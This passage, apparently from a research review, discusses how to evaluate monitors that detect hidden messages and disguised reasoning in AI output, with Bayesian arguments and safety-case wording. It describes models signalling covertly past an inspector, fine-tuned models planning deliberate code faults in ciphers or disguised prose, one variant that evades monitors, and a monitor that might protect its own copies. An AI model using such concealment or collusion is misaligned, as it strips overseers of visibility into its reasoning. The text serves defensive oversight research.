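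Suppose the changes in four copies have sizes 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along one direction and 6, 1, 3 and 2 along another. The second has the larger average, 3 compared with 1, but it varies far more. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the first direction and about 0.9 for the second, so the steadier direction scores much higher. Egan and colleagues then amplify that direction in the model and check which topics appear in its output. They recovered the animal preferences without knowing in advance what to look for, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

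The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied data sets from the same teacher, and it would miss a trait that only some of those data sets passed on.

Subliminal learning met all the conditions for a hidden channel. The teacher had some freedom in choosing the numbers, the student usually shared the teacher's starting weights, and the effect appeared when someone asked the student about animals. Knowing these conditions helped researchers who examined the student but did little for those who examined the numbers. This suggests that a good score is less likely to carry over to a channel no one designed for a monitor that reads text than for a method that measures effects.

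### Three ways to test transfer

Researchers can test whether results carry over to new schemes without having to invent the schemes themselves.

A researcher can freeze a monitor, its prompt and its threshold on a set date, then test it on every suitable scheme that other people publish in the following year. She can't tune the monitor to those schemes, even by accident, and she doesn't choose which ones to hold out. If the monitor is a language model, she should also freeze its weights and block its web access. She could get an answer sooner by testing an old model on schemes published after its training data ended.

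If the monitor meets the standard for 9 of 12 later schemes, its estimated success rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 43 to 95. Those figures apply to schemes that people publish, which may be easier to describe than ones a model would learn. Published schemes may also be harder to catch, because their designers tested them against existing monitors. As with held-out families, training a newer monitor on the schemes the first one failed to catch would show whether they are hard to detect even after training.

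The image researchers came close to this design when they trained a detector on their own algorithm and tested it on other people's, but they chose among algorithms that already existed. This design is still largely a proposal for monitors of AI text.

A researcher can ask a series of models, from weak to strong, to design schemes for the same payload and kind of cover text, then test one fixed monitor on all the messages. If recall stays level as the designers improve, there is some reason to expect it to hold for the next model. If recall falls from 90 to 80 to 70 per cent, it will probably be lower still for the next model.

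The word game described earlier gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. When models were told to be covert, the Inspector flagged 46 per cent of the word pairs on which the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, signalled successfully, and about 5 per cent of those on which the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did. But the pattern isn't consistent. The Inspector flagged 28 per cent of the successes of gpt-oss-120b, the third most successful model at covert signalling, and 6 per cent or less for four other models, three of which were less successful than gpt-oss-120b.

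A steady trend in recall could also end suddenly, with no sign of the change in earlier results. If a designer switched from its own clumsy code to a published undetectable scheme, the monitor's recall would drop straight to its false-positive rate.

Developers will have better monitors as well as better models, so the researcher can repeat the test with a monitor that improves along with the designers. Schroeder de Witt expects better monitoring to help less than it seems, because it mainly reduces how much information gets through, while better agents can do more harm with what remains. The test could measure how much information gets through, but not how much harm agents could do with it.

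**Using the writer as the monitor.** If a model that can write disguised reasoning can also recognise it, a developer could use copies of a future model to monitor it, without anticipating its schemes. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning versions of GPT-4.1 to plan deliberate faults in small programs while reasoning in a cipher or in disguised prose. They then asked each version to tell such plans from honest reasoning.

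In most cases, the fine-tuned version was a better monitor than the original model. The improvement was large for ciphers and modest for disguised prose, where the AUC rose from 0.796 to 0.916. Much of the gain on disguised prose didn't depend on exposure to the disguise, because a version trained on undisguised examples and given a prompt warning about encoding reached 0.893.

GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, improved little. When the researchers used a monitor's scores to make the disguised reasoning less suspicious, they produced one variant that neither the original model nor the model that wrote it could easily recognise. So a model that can write disguised reasoning can't always spot it. The researchers also assumed that the monitor was trying to help. A model trying to protect its copies could give their reasoning low suspicion scores.

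### Why a miss counts for more than a catch

Missing one known scheme shows that a monitor does not cover all schemes, but catching one is much weaker evidence that it does, because a monitor with narrow abilities might have caught it too.

Suppose a researcher has one of two monitors but doesn't know which. The broad one catches 99 per cent of schemes of any kind, while the narrow one catches 95 per cent of familiar schemes and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

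| Result | Probability if broad | Probability if narrow | Effect on the odds that it is broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a familiar scheme | 99% | 95% | Multiplied by 1.04 |
| Misses a familiar scheme | 1% | 5% | Divided by 5 |
| Catches an unfamiliar scheme | 99% | 20% | Multiplied by 5 |

Catching ten familiar schemes in a row multiplies the odds by only 1.5, if the results are independent, and a single miss more than cancels that gain. Catching one unfamiliar scheme raises the odds as much as catching about 39 familiar ones. A scheme published after the monitor was frozen, or one that leaves a different kind of trace, is therefore a better test than another variation on first-letter encoding.

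A miss counts against a developer's claim about a monitor only if the researcher has confirmed that the message contains the payload and that the claim covers the scheme. One missed message doesn't refute a claim of 95 per cent recall, but missing most of the messages made with a scheme does refute a claim that the monitor covers that scheme. A miss on a provably undetectable scheme refutes only a claim that no monitor could have met by reading text.

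Developers increasingly make such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The wording of each claim should match the evidence. These examples use invented results, all at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Result | What the safety case can say | What it should not say |
|---|---|---|
| Caught 970 of 1,000 first-letter messages | "The monitor flags about 97 per cent of first-letter messages like those tested." | "The monitor detects hidden messages." |
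| Caught 20 of 1,000 synonym messages | "The monitor does not cover synonym messages. We assume that they get through." | "The monitor detects most kinds of hidden message." |
| Met the standard for 9 of 12 schemes published later | "The monitor caught most of the schemes that people published in the year after we froze it." | "The monitor will catch three-quarters of the schemes that future models invent." |

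For a result in the second row, the developer has to strengthen another part of the argument, because anyone can use a known scheme. The developer can remove the free choices the scheme depends on, add another check, or show that a message of that size could do no serious harm.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on information can support a limit on harm only if a developer establishes at least one of three facts: the sender doesn't act strategically, the agents lack the shared understanding to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could pass on (the average number of bits needed to convey it). The third is hard to show because a channel that an engineer would normally dismiss as negligible could still be large enough to convey a harmful fact. If a damaging diagnosis applies to half of all patients, conveying whether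 one patient has it takes one bit. If it applies to one patient in a hundred, it takes only 0.08 bits on average.
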